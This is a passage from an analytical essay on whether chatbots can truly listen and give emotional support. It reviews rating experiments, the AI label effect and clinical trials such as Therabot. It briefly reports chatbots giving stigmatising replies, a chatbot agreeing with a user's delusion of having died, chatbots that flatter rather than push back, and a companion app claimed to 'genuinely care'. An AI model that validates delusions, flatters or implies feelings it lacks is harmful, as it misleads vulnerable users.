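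The psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden's "analytic third" is a psychological space that therapist and patient create between them, in which feelings can take a form that neither would have reached alone. For example, the carer's therapist might notice that she herself has started choosing her words carefully, as if she expected the carer to snap at her. If she mentions it, the two of them may work out that the carer hears every offer of help as criticism. They could discover this only because the therapist had reactions of her own. *The Artificial Third* uses a similar phrase differently, to describe AI as an extra presence alongside the patient and therapist that can enhance the human relationship but not replace it.

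Mahat-Shamir and colleagues think chatbots offer "structured mirroring" instead. A user expresses a feeling, and the chatbot reflects, organises and validates it without adding an independent point of view. In their example, someone is overwhelmed by their mother's decline. The chatbot calls this heavy and painful, suggests that the person is both concerned for her and afraid of what her decline means for them, and asks which part they would like to explore.

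The example does not support their claim very well. The user never mentioned being afraid for themselves, so the chatbot added that, and it might be something the user had not noticed. An advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA) goes further and calls ChatGPT "structurally, an echo". But an echo could not have told Cao and colleagues' dizzy patient that low blood pressure might be the cause. If otherness means telling people things they did not know or had not considered, LLMs provide some of it.

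Defenders of the argument therefore need to point to something other than new content. Their best candidate is that the sister's view is her own. She formed it over thirty years of knowing the carer, she can be hurt if the carer dismisses it, and she will still hold it tomorrow. A chatbot's suggestion may be just as perceptive, but it does not come from anyone's life. Ogden's third is even harder for a chatbot to supply because it requires a therapist whose own feelings change in response to the patient. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues leave the consequences open and do not claim that chatbots are inherently incapable of producing lasting change.

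### A therapist's horror

Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), in *A bridge, not a destination*, studied 7,949 comments on ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. One commenter said the most helpful moment in their own therapy came when the therapist was visibly shocked to hear about their childhood and admitted that no child should ever have to experience such things. "The abject horror she had is what really started helping me heal," the commenter wrote, and called this one of the biggest reasons AI could never truly replace therapy.

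This is one person's account of recovery, so it cannot show that the horror caused the recovery. The researchers also reworded some comments to protect people's privacy. But the account is useful for working out what a chatbot's reply would lack, because a chatbot could easily and truthfully write that no child should have to go through that.

The most obvious difference is that the therapist was moved. She had presumably heard many painful histories, so her shock was evidence that this one was far from normal. If a chatbot describes most troubles as heavy and painful, a user learns little from hearing those words. Developers could train a model to save its strongest words for extreme cases. But the commenter may have valued the fact that their past had upset another person, and training a model can't provide that. The therapist's horror was an example of countertransference, meaning a therapist's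 own emotional reactions to a patient. Some psychiatrists in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean study, saw it as a strength that chatbots are free of such reactions.

Memory is a smaller difference between a chatbot and a therapist than it first appears. A chatbot can store the commenter's history and refer to it a year later, perhaps more accurately than the therapist could. The therapist might also find herself remembering it on a train, or hear the next patient's story differently because of it. If this matters, it is mainly because it is further evidence that she was moved.

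She is also answerable for what she said. She has taken the commenter's side, so if she later hinted that the parents had meant well, she would owe an explanation, and the commenter could reasonably feel betrayed. *Why care resists coding* describes caregiving in general as a practice that remains "answerable to patients' vulnerability over time". A chatbot that contradicted itself might apologise well, but neither the apology nor the original statement would bind anyone. Answerability can also be useful beyond the conversation. According to a project description on the website of the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), Kreitmair plans to argue that clinicians' moral distress is a valuable sign of where ethical problems lie. Chatbots do not have this reaction, so a service that handed them its most troubling conversations might miss some of these problems.

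Finally, the therapist could have doubted the story or changed the subject, so her siding with the commenter meant something. But the case fits Kreitmair's condition of voluntariness awkwardly, because people do not choose to be horrified, even though the therapist chose to admit that she was. Her reaction was probably convincing partly because it would have been hard to fake.

### When nobody is there to judge

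A visible reaction is also a risk. Another patient might have seen the therapist's horror and decided that their past was too terrible to mention again. Some people avoid the risk by not telling anyone. One of the YouTube commenters had people to confide in but wrote, "I just don't like talking about trauma to real people."

An experiment by Lucas, Gratch and others (2014), which Mahat-Shamir and colleagues cite, tested this. A virtual human, an animated character on a screen, interviewed participants about their health. The researchers led some participants to believe that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who thought it was a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information and tried less to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This suggests that they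 opened up because they thought no person was listening. In a Korean study that Psychotherapy Notes describes, people were less open with a chatbot if it used a real human's picture and they thought it had thoughts and feelings.

Some people turn to chatbots to avoid burdening others, as well as to avoid judgement. *I Really Feel Heard by AI* (Zhan, 2026) describes Lily, a 24-year-old Chinese graduate who moved back in with her parents after failing to find work in London. When her boyfriend left her, her parents told her it was her own fault. At night, once the sister who shared her bedroom was asleep, she went over the breakup with the chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Zhan, her friend of six years, asked why she had not come to her instead. Lily answered that Zhan was also the one who looked after everybody in her family, and that she did not want to be a burden. She knew that the chatbot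 was not a person and compared it to "a blanket woven from words".

For Lily, a friend's attention would have created an obligation to give something back, and the chatbot's attention did not. Her case counters the view that an encounter without recognition is always worse than one with it. But it does not show that a chatbot can recognise people, because the benefit depends on its inability to do so.

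Kreitmair also answers it by arguing that acceptance has value only if the other person could have disapproved, so a chatbot that cannot disapprove cannot accept anyone either. If the carer tells a chatbot that they hit their mother and it replies kindly, the carer may think it would have been kind to anybody. If the carer tells the sister, and she is angry but still visits on Sunday, the carer has learned that someone who knows the worst has not given up on them. Therapists are a less clear case, because good ones try never to disapprove, and patients know this.

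Still, disclosure and acceptance are separate benefits, and some people may need to say something aloud with nobody listening before they can risk telling another person. Another YouTube commenter said it was fine for AI to be the first "person" someone felt safe opening up to, as long as it was not the last.

The claim that chatbots don't judge also needs qualifying, because they gave stigmatising answers in Moore and colleagues' tests. A user may feel free from judgement even when the replies reflect common prejudices.

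### Writing to no one, and people who do not listen

People also find relief in writing things that nobody will ever read. One of Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga's commenters called AI "a diary that talks back", and Lily used it partly in that way, to piece together an account of a breakup she could not understand. The comparison is a good reason to think that people can be helped without a listener, but anyone who defends chatbots as diaries has agreed that nobody is listening.

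The comparison to a diary may also fail for people who hoped for more than that. In *Skin in the Game*, an essay in TAP Magazine, a therapist describes asking an AI system for help and feeling more alone after reading its reply. One of the therapist's patients, however, said of AI, "It listens without getting tired."

Another reply is that people often fail to recognise each other. Lily's parents treated her grief as a flaw in her character. Clinicians hurry, and Mahat-Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that therapy between humans can involve misunderstandings, breakdowns in the relationship and little benefit. They defend therapists because real engagement between two people is at least possible with them. That is a reasonable defence of therapy as a practice, but it would not have helped Lily, who had no therapist in her home town and could not afford the ones online. Kreitmair responds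 to the shortage of clinicians by saying that health systems do not have to settle for inadequate encounters. That is a fair demand to make of a health system, but it does little to help someone who is awake at night and needs support. The reply about human failures therefore works as a comparison of the help people can actually get. It does not answer the claim that a chatbot cannot recognise anyone, because a parent who fails to recognise a child was still capable of doing so.

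### Building in memory and disagreement

Engineers tend to reply that the missing abilities can be added. This works well against some versions of the argument. APsA's columnist writes that AI "by design, declines to push back", which is common in current chatbots but not inevitable. To work around it, one YouTube commenter asked AI to argue both sides of a question, and Lily reworded her prompts to get more criticism. An objection based only on chatbots forgetting or flattering users would no longer apply to a chatbot that did neither.

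Disagreement on request is limited, however, because Lily decided when she wanted criticism and could stop it by changing the prompt. People usually contradict each other without being asked. Developers could train a chatbot to do this too, and it might then tell the carer, unprompted, that the mother is not safe with them tonight. That would give the carer a point of view they had not chosen and could not easily switch off, which is much of what therapists want from otherness. But it would not make anyone answerable for the judgement. Someone who thinks that being listened to requires an answerable person would still say that nobody had listened to the carer, even if the chatbot was right.

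## Whether people feel heard by a language model

No experiment could convince someone who thinks a listener has to be answerable that a chatbot can give emotional support, because good ratings don't make a chatbot answerable. On the recipient account, though, the question can be tested, since what counts is whether the carer feels heard. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people to rate written replies. In the simplest experiments, outsiders judge replies to somebody else's troubles. In the most realistic, people chat live about their own troubles and know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Outsiders rate LLMs' replies well above people's, but the lead shrinks as the experiments become more realistic.

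### Ratings by outsiders

For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of painful ones, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five of ten writers whom a panel had judged most compassionate. Fifty-four readers, who did not know who had written each reply, rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the people 3.50 (d = 0.73). GPT-4's lead was larger for painful events (0.85 points) than for happy ones (0.32).

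The third experiment compared GPT-4's replies with those of five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The 126 readers who did not know the source rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher and preferred them 74% of the time. The result is less of a criticism of the volunteers than it may seem, because they are trained to help people by telephone. Other readers rated the volunteers' written replies about as compassionate as those of the selected laypeople, so crisis training may not do much to improve a short message to a stranger.

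*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, using questions from real patients. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot more empathic than the professionals, and the two exceptions concerned dermatology. Across 13 pooled studies of ChatGPT, its replies were rated 0.87 standard deviations more empathic than the professionals', so a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated above a randomly chosen professional's about 73% of the time. In the one study of mental health questions, GPT-4 scored 0.97 standard deviations higher on empathy than licensed mental health professionals.

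However, none of the raters had asked the questions themselves. They were clinicians, students, members of the public or patients standing in for the people who had, and most rated empathy with a single question. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, and it found the smallest lead for ChatGPT of any study in the pool (0.15). The length of the replies may also explain part of ChatGPT's lead. When plastic surgeons and their colleagues answered questions about reconstructive surgery, ChatGPT's full replies were rated higher than theirs, but its brief replies were not rated significantly higher.

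AI's lead is smaller when researchers look beyond health professionals. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a pooled estimate of d = 0.55 for short empathic replies, from the review *AI-Generated Empathy*. At that effect size, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

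### Ratings by recipients

Outsiders may admire a reply that would not help the person in distress. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, came closer to the recipient's perspective by asking 431 people to imagine that a stranger had abused them on social media and that they had reached out for support. Each person read three replies, one from GPT-4o, one from a mental health professional and one from a layperson, and rated how heard each made them feel on a seven-point scale developed by Roos and colleagues. GPT-4o averaged 5.43, the laypeople 4.39 and the professionals 4.15. The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves.

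Much of GPT-4o's lead in making people feel heard may have come from its advice. Bergner and colleagues drew these replies from a set of 3,652, in which LLMs suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping and people suggested 1.3. The LLMs' suggestions included reporting the harasser and turning to friends, while laypeople mostly recommended ignoring or blocking the harasser. Participants also felt more able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies. Bergner and colleagues think this was partly because they felt heard, but a useful plan could instead have made them feel heard, as an explanation did for Cao and colleagues' dizzy patient.

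In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that the AI's replies scored higher on every measure, including feeling heard, feeling understood and connection to the writer. Because participants described their own troubles, the result is better evidence about recipients than Bergner and colleagues' study of imagined abuse, though it concerns only one written reply.

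*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with each other, rather than with people, to learn which part of a chatbot's behaviour makes people feel heard. One was a companion that the researchers designed to be empathetic, another was an assistant that showed no empathy, and a third could do only basic tasks. Because all three were chatbots, any difference between them must have come from how they replied. The study measured how lonely people felt, how heard they felt, and how well the chatbot performed, for example whether it kept track of the conversation. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than performance did. This is a statistical association, though, and people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have rated the chatbot more generously.

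De Freitas and colleagues also found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. Participants underestimated how much it would help.

### The AI label effect

The AI label effect is the drop in ratings when people think an AI wrote a message. To measure it, Yin and colleagues varied both who wrote a reply and who it was labeled as coming from, so some participants read an AI's reply under a human label. Participants felt more heard when they believed a person had replied. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI's better replies roughly offset the effect of its label, so people felt equally heard by the AI and by the person when the labels were accurate.

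*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* isolates the effect of the label more simply. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers told participants at random that a person or an AI had written them. Participants rated replies labeled as human as more empathic. Since the wording did not depend on the label, the difference must come from what participants believed about the source.

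Ovsyannikova and colleagues instead tested what happens when readers are told truthfully whether a person or GPT-4 wrote each reply. GPT-4 still led after disclosure, but its lead over the selected laypeople fell from 0.65 points to 0.27, and its lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38. Some of this drop may have come from readers rating the human replies higher, rather than rating GPT-4's lower. In a further experiment with 58 readers who all knew the sources, GPT-4's largest lead was on how caring the replies were (3.24 to 2.69). Since they knew which replies came from a program, they were probably rating how much care the words expressed, not whether the writer cared.

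The label can matter more to people who are actually seeking support. Howcroft and colleagues cite a case from online emotional-support chats in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones until they learned that AI had been involved.

Wenger and colleagues note that people are also averse to advice from AI about relationships, moral dilemmas and social issues, so the label effect may partly reflect a general distrust of AI as well as a wish for support from someone who cares. Distrust does not seem to explain the whole effect, because the preference for human sources in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* centred on replies that expressed shared feeling, as the provider account would predict.

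### Choosing a person or a chatbot

Outside the laboratory, people usually decide whom to confide in before they get a reply. Wenger and colleagues gave participants two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and truthfully told them that each deck held replies from the source on its label. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose a deck, read a reply from it and rated the reply. In the fourth study, they wrote about six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers later sent them replies to up to two of the six.

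| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected laypeople and crisis volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |
| 4 | 148 adults | Online strangers, one per participant | 58.4% | 0.26 (feeling heard) |

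Participants chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". Neither effect was very strong. People chose the AI about 40% of the time, and its rating advantage fell from more than 0.8 points to less than 0.3 when the human writers were better or the troubles were real. Participants did not reliably rate the AI's replies above good human replies for authenticity or for their sense of connection to the writer.

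The design favours the AI in one respect, because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Anyone who always chose a human never rated an AI reply, so the comparison leaves out the people most opposed to AI empathy, who might have rated it worst. In the fourth study, 119 of the 140 people who returned to rate their replies had chosen each source at least once.

These studies also test the idea that empathy is valuable because it demands something of the giver. Participants felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and this link was generally stronger for human replies. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the people had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Readers cannot see effort in a written reply, so they probably infer it from length and detail. A short, sincere reply from a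 tired friend may therefore seem to have taken less effort than a chatbot's longer one.

### Live conversations

Shi and colleagues let people talk with the source they were rating. In three studies with 1,951 participants, they asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, then say what they would expect from sharing it with an AI chatbot and with a human stranger, and which they would prefer. The table shows which source people expected more from, and by how many points on a seven-point scale.

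| Expectation | All participants | Those who chose the AI | Those who chose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human by 0.79 | Human by 0.10 | Human by 2.24 |
| Good advice | No clear difference | AI by 0.63 | Human by 1.26 |
| Freedom from judgement | AI by 1.32 | AI by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Confidentiality | AI by 0.39 | AI by 1.04 | Human by 0.97 |

On average, participants expected the AI to match a human on advice but give less support, which seems to mildly favour the guidance-only claim. But the averages combine two groups. People who chose a human thought a human would be better at both. People who chose the AI thought it would give better advice and nearly as much support, and they were most attracted by the prospect of not being judged. Between 63% and 76% of participants in each study chose the AI. Wenger and colleagues' participants mostly chose humans,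 and Shi and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a live conversation made people more worried about a stranger's judgement.

In the second and third studies, the researchers ignored these choices and randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with either an AI (GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant. AI and human partners had the same instructions to be supportive, and participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

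Participants who chose the AI and got it rated the empathy they received 0.72 points higher than those who chose the AI but got a person, and 0.78 points higher than those who chose a person and got one. Among people who wanted a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy or enjoyment, although they were somewhat more satisfied with it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the AI advantage in earlier research comes mainly from people who prefer AI. This seems right as a description, but the experiment did not randomise preference. People who choose AI may differ in other ways, such as being more afraid of judgement, so the result does not show that choosing makes the support better.

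The finding is also less discouraging for chatbots than it first appears, because people who had wanted a human got about as much empathy from the AI as similar people got from a human. They had expected little emotional support from the AI, but after five minutes their rating had risen to the level at which the AI's supporters started. Those who had wanted a human and got one reported 0.69 points less emotional support than they had expected. This may be partly because the human listeners had to type, and they averaged 15 words a message while the AI averaged 57.

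Human listeners did better on judgement, with participants rating them 1.23 points less judgemental after the chat than they had expected. This may explain why the five-minute chats shifted preferences mostly towards people. Among participants who talked to a person, the share who would choose an AI next time fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to the AI, it barely changed, going from about 68% to 70.1%. A short conversation with a kind stranger seems to have reassured many people who would otherwise have avoided one. Shi and colleagues emphasise instead that contact with AI makes people more willing to return to it, and a 28-day trial in the same paper found a shift in that direction.

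### Whether the support depends on deception

The label effect seems to create a dilemma for anyone who offers support through AI. If people feel most heard when they think a person is replying, the most effective support involves deceiving them, and telling them that an AI is replying weakens it. A critic could conclude that a chatbot cannot honestly give support worth having.

That conclusion follows only if AI support is too weak to be useful once people know its source, and the experiments do not suggest that it is. With accurate labels, the AI did better than people in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' and Wenger and colleagues' studies and as well as people in Yin and colleagues'. In Shi and colleagues' live chats, it did better among people who wanted an AI and about as well among those who did not. None of these experiments found that a correctly labelled AI did significantly worse than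 a correctly labelled person. Disclosure reduces the AI's advantage, but its support remains at least comparable with a stranger's.

Hiding that a message came from AI can also make people trust human helpers less. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* found that merely suspecting AI editing lowered people's ratings. If a helpline passed off AI messages as human and callers found out, they would have reason to doubt every message, including the ones its volunteers wrote.

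People who know they are talking to an AI can still be misled about whether it cares about them. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement for the companion app Replika, which promises to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". Users know that Replika is an AI, but the advertisement still encourages a belief that nobody has shown to be true. Inzlicht and colleagues, who defend AI empathy, write that expressions of empathy can leave people "feeling that someone is concerned for them". If that feeling includes the belief that someone is concerned, a chatbot that has no concern can produce it only by misleading people, even if it is labelled as an AI.

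People also mention feeling validated and understood, which a chatbot can more easily provide honestly. It can describe the carer's evening accurately and explain that many carers lose their temper, without claiming to be moved. Labelling a reply as AI-written also seems to do the least harm to replies of this kind. A chatbot that avoided claiming to have feelings would probably seem less warm, but its replies would lose less of their effect when people remembered they were talking to a chatbot.

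### The placebo comparison

Thornton gives another reason for caution in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, which compares AI empathy to a placebo. A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. A doctor who secretly prescribes one may help the patient and still do something wrong, and Thornton thinks something similar could be true of AI empathy.

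Expectations seem to affect how people experience chatbots. A 2023 report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes an experiment in which researchers told more than 300 people different things about a mental health chatbot before they used it, and likened the effect of those beliefs to a placebo. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that people who had wanted an AI felt more empathy from it than people who had wanted a human, although they found no difference in empathy when they used an LLM to score the AI's messages to the two groups. Some of the effect must therefore have come from the people themselves.

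Other results are hard to explain as a placebo effect. If the benefit came only from expectation, people who expected little should have benefited little. But Shi and colleagues' participants who preferred humans got more support from the AI than they had expected, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants underestimated how much an AI companion would relieve their loneliness. The wording of replies also matters, which expectation alone would not explain. When replies carried the same label, Yin and colleagues' participants felt more heard by those the AI wrote than by those people wrote.

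The comparison also depends on an assumption about the active ingredient of emotional support. If that ingredient is another person's care, then a chatbot's sympathy is a placebo however well it works, as the provider account implies. If it is an accurate, kind response to what someone has said, a chatbot's reply contains some of it. The analogy doesn't show which account is right, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts the second.

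Thornton's ethical worry is harder to dismiss, because a treatment can work and still be a poor substitute for a better one. But the objection about deception is much weaker when people know what they are getting. Patients who choose a sugar pill after a doctor has told them what it is are not deceived, and people who knowingly confide in a chatbot are in a similar position.

### Feeling heard by something known to be a machine

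Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared some of their chats and gave interviews. Twenty-two described moving from difficult emotions to better ones during or after a conversation, and mentioned feeling calm, reassured, validated and heard. They knew they were using a machine, and many valued that. One participant, April, said it "can't form opinions about you".

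Most participants said the AI gave them the illusion of talking to a friend, but they also described it as an information system that had never lived. Syrl said that the AI did not understand her "on a semantic or an emotional level", but also compared it to a best friend. Another participant, Xiam, felt unseen by the AI's replies, rewrote the instructions she had given it, and then felt "more seen". Her case suggests that people can get part of what they want from being heard even when they know they arranged it themselves.

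This is good evidence that people can feel comforted even when they have been told they are talking to an AI, but the study cannot show how often this happens. Volpato and colleagues recruited people who already used AI regularly for support, which left out those who had tried it and found it hollow. Thirteen of the 24 participants also described stigma or conflict with others over their use, and one said that talking to a robot about feelings could seem stupid. The researchers also warn that the AI's consistently personal, positive language seemed to discourage people from remembering that it was a machine. A notice at the start of a conversation may therefore not be enough, because someone can read it and later stop thinking about it.

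### Strangers, short exchanges and healthy volunteers

Almost all of these experiments compared the chatbot with a stranger who typed a short message. These people ranged from students to crisis volunteers and doctors, but few knew the person they were comforting. Only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review involved professionals replying to their own patients with access to earlier records. The carer might realistically turn to a sister or a therapist instead of a chatbot. Either could say something that a stranger could not, such as "You were like this when Dad was ill, and you got through it." Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a friend or therapist might change their results. The experiments therefore support conclusions about how chatbots compare with strangers, which matter to people who have nobody else to turn to, but they don't show that a chatbot can replace someone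 close.

The exchanges were also brief. Most studies used one reply, and even the live chats lasted five minutes. An article in Quartz (2026) explains that therapists build a bond over many sessions, partly by noticing what patients leave unsaid. A chatbot that writes an excellent first reply may not do this well. But repeated use could help the AI, since people might become less wary of it. Wenger and colleagues also suggest that, because they mostly asked participants for positive judgements, a reply that felt both comforting and uncanny could have scored well.

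Finally, few participants were seeking treatment. Most were paid online volunteers or students, and many rated replies to troubles they had only imagined. Volpato and colleagues' participants had real troubles, but the study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. Someone with severe depression may find it hard to believe a kind message from anybody. In someone with psychosis, a high score for feeling heard could be a sign that something had gone wrong, because they may feel heard by a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. Noni did this when it sympathised with a person who believed they had died.

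## What the clinical trials show about the relationship with a chatbot

People can feel heard in a five-minute chat and still be just as depressed a month later. Clinical trials follow people for weeks and measure their symptoms, and some recruit people with clinical conditions, whom the rating experiments mostly left out. Trials also bear on the claim that chatbots can offer only guidance. If a chatbot relieves the carer's depression, it may have done so by teaching techniques that work, which is guidance, or because the carer trusts it and feels understood, which is closer to emotional support. Researchers usually assess the second possibility with questionnaires about the working alliance, which Bordin described as a mix of agreed goals, agreed tasks and personal bond.

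### The benchmark from human therapy

Patients who have a better alliance with their therapist tend to get better results. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (equivalent to d = 0.58). Alliance therefore predicts about 8% of the variation in outcomes. At that correlation, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance would be expected to have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The link was similar across types of therapy, and only 2% of the correlations were negative.

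The correlation between alliance and outcome depends on when patients rate the alliance. Ratings from the first five sessions correlated with outcome at 0.22, and those from the last few sessions at 0.30. The early correlation corresponds to about 5% of the variation in outcome, the share *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) gives. Early ratings are the fairer test because patients near the end of therapy already know how well it has gone.

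Even an early rating does not show that the alliance causes improvement. A patient who feels better after two sessions may credit the therapist and rate the alliance highly, and a patient who trusts people easily might do well with anyone. Flückiger and colleagues examined 66 studies that had adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. They also cite research that tracked patients session by session, in which symptoms tended to improve after the alliance did. These findings make it likely that the alliance contributes something. However, a decisive experiment would have to randomly assign patients to a good or a bad relationship, which Flückiger and colleagues consider ethically and conceptually impossible.

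The alliance also seems to matter when patient and therapist never meet. In 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, almost the same as in person. Most of these people took online CBT courses before LLM chatbots existed, so the result doesn't show that the correlation holds without a therapist.

### The Therabot trial

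In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published the best-known trial of an LLM chatbot. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes its design and weaknesses. The researchers recruited 210 US adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

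Therabot users' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell by an average of 6.13 points in four weeks, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the average drops were 7.93 and 4.22 points. A drop of five points or more is usually considered clinically meaningful. Therabot users also improved more than people on the waiting list on anxiety (d = 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight) and on concerns about weight (d = 0.82 and 0.63). Only seven people dropped out.

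On average, users sent Therabot 260 messages and talked to it on 24 days. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as a sample of psychotherapy outpatients had rated theirs with human therapists. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as much as with a professional.

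The trial does not show that people got better because they had formed a relationship with the chatbot. The outpatients came from a different study and may have differed from the Therabot users in many ways. The people on the waiting list had no helper to rate, so the researchers could not test whether a better alliance accounted for the difference between the groups. Heinz and colleagues also designed Therabot to provide both therapeutic techniques and a relationship, so either could have contributed to the improvement. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes them on the promise of chatbots that combine "evidence-based techniques and important nonspecific factors", meaning the ingredients that different therapies share, such as the alliance.

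Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted users 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Around 27% of participants were already receiving treatment, and all participants knew which group they were in.

### What a waiting list cannot separate

Suppose the carer joined this trial and got Therabot, while someone with the same symptoms went on the waiting list. Therabot would respond to what the carer wrote, which is the closest it comes to listening, and teach exercises from CBT. It would also take up some of the carer's attention every day and give the carer a reason to expect to feel better. The person on the waiting list would get none of these. The 3.5-point difference between the groups at four weeks therefore combines the effects of listening, technique, attention and expectation, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

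The waiting list was still useful because people often join a study when they feel unusually bad and then improve anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Without the comparison, Heinz and colleagues might have credited Therabot with the 2.63-point improvement that people made while waiting. But a waiting list can make a treatment look better than it is, since people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere.

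Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, describe two ways a control can make a trial's results misleading. If the control is much less engaging than the chatbot, the chatbot's benefit looks too large. If the control contains an ingredient that works, it can hide a real benefit. They think the first problem is particularly serious for LLMs, because a conversation that seems intelligent and empathetic may raise people's expectations more than older apps did. Two trials from 2026 used more demanding comparisons than a waiting list, and their results were less favorable to purpose-built chatbots.

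### Comparisons with ChatGPT and a workbook

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which identifies a problem and guides the person to a small step that would improve things. Another group talked to ChatGPT nine times about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapist. The third group only filled in questionnaires.

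Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = −0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = −0.44) than in the third group. Both differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the 3.3 points that the researchers cite as the smallest improvement patients would notice. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or how much depression interfered with people's lives, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome.

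A specially designed technique therefore added little to a conversation with ChatGPT. Psychotherapy researchers have long taken similar results from different therapies as a sign that much of the benefit comes from what the therapies share, and by the same reasoning, much of the benefit here would come from the relationship. But ChatGPT offers plenty of advice unprompted, so its group probably got some technique too, and the researchers did not measure the alliance. The sample was also small, and the difference between the chatbots in depression could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and more than a third of participants never filled in the final survey.

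The company Limbic took nearly the opposite approach, keeping the technique the same and removing the conversation for the comparison group. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 used Limbic's app and the rest used a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. The app delivered the exercises through dialogue, and its "Let's Chat" feature offered active listening and empathetic replies in the style of Rogers's person-centred therapy. Because only the app offered conversation, any extra benefit from it would have been some evidence that conversation itself helps.

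People used the app more than the workbook, opening it 9.6 times on average and spending 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes. They also found it more personal. But their symptoms did not improve more. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, a difference that was not statistically significant. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount in both groups.

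| Trial | Group | Length | Average change in PHQ-9 depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Therabot | 4 weeks | −6.13 |
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | −2.63 |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind | 3 weeks | −2.03 |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | −1.83 |
| Kuta and colleagues | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | +0.64 |
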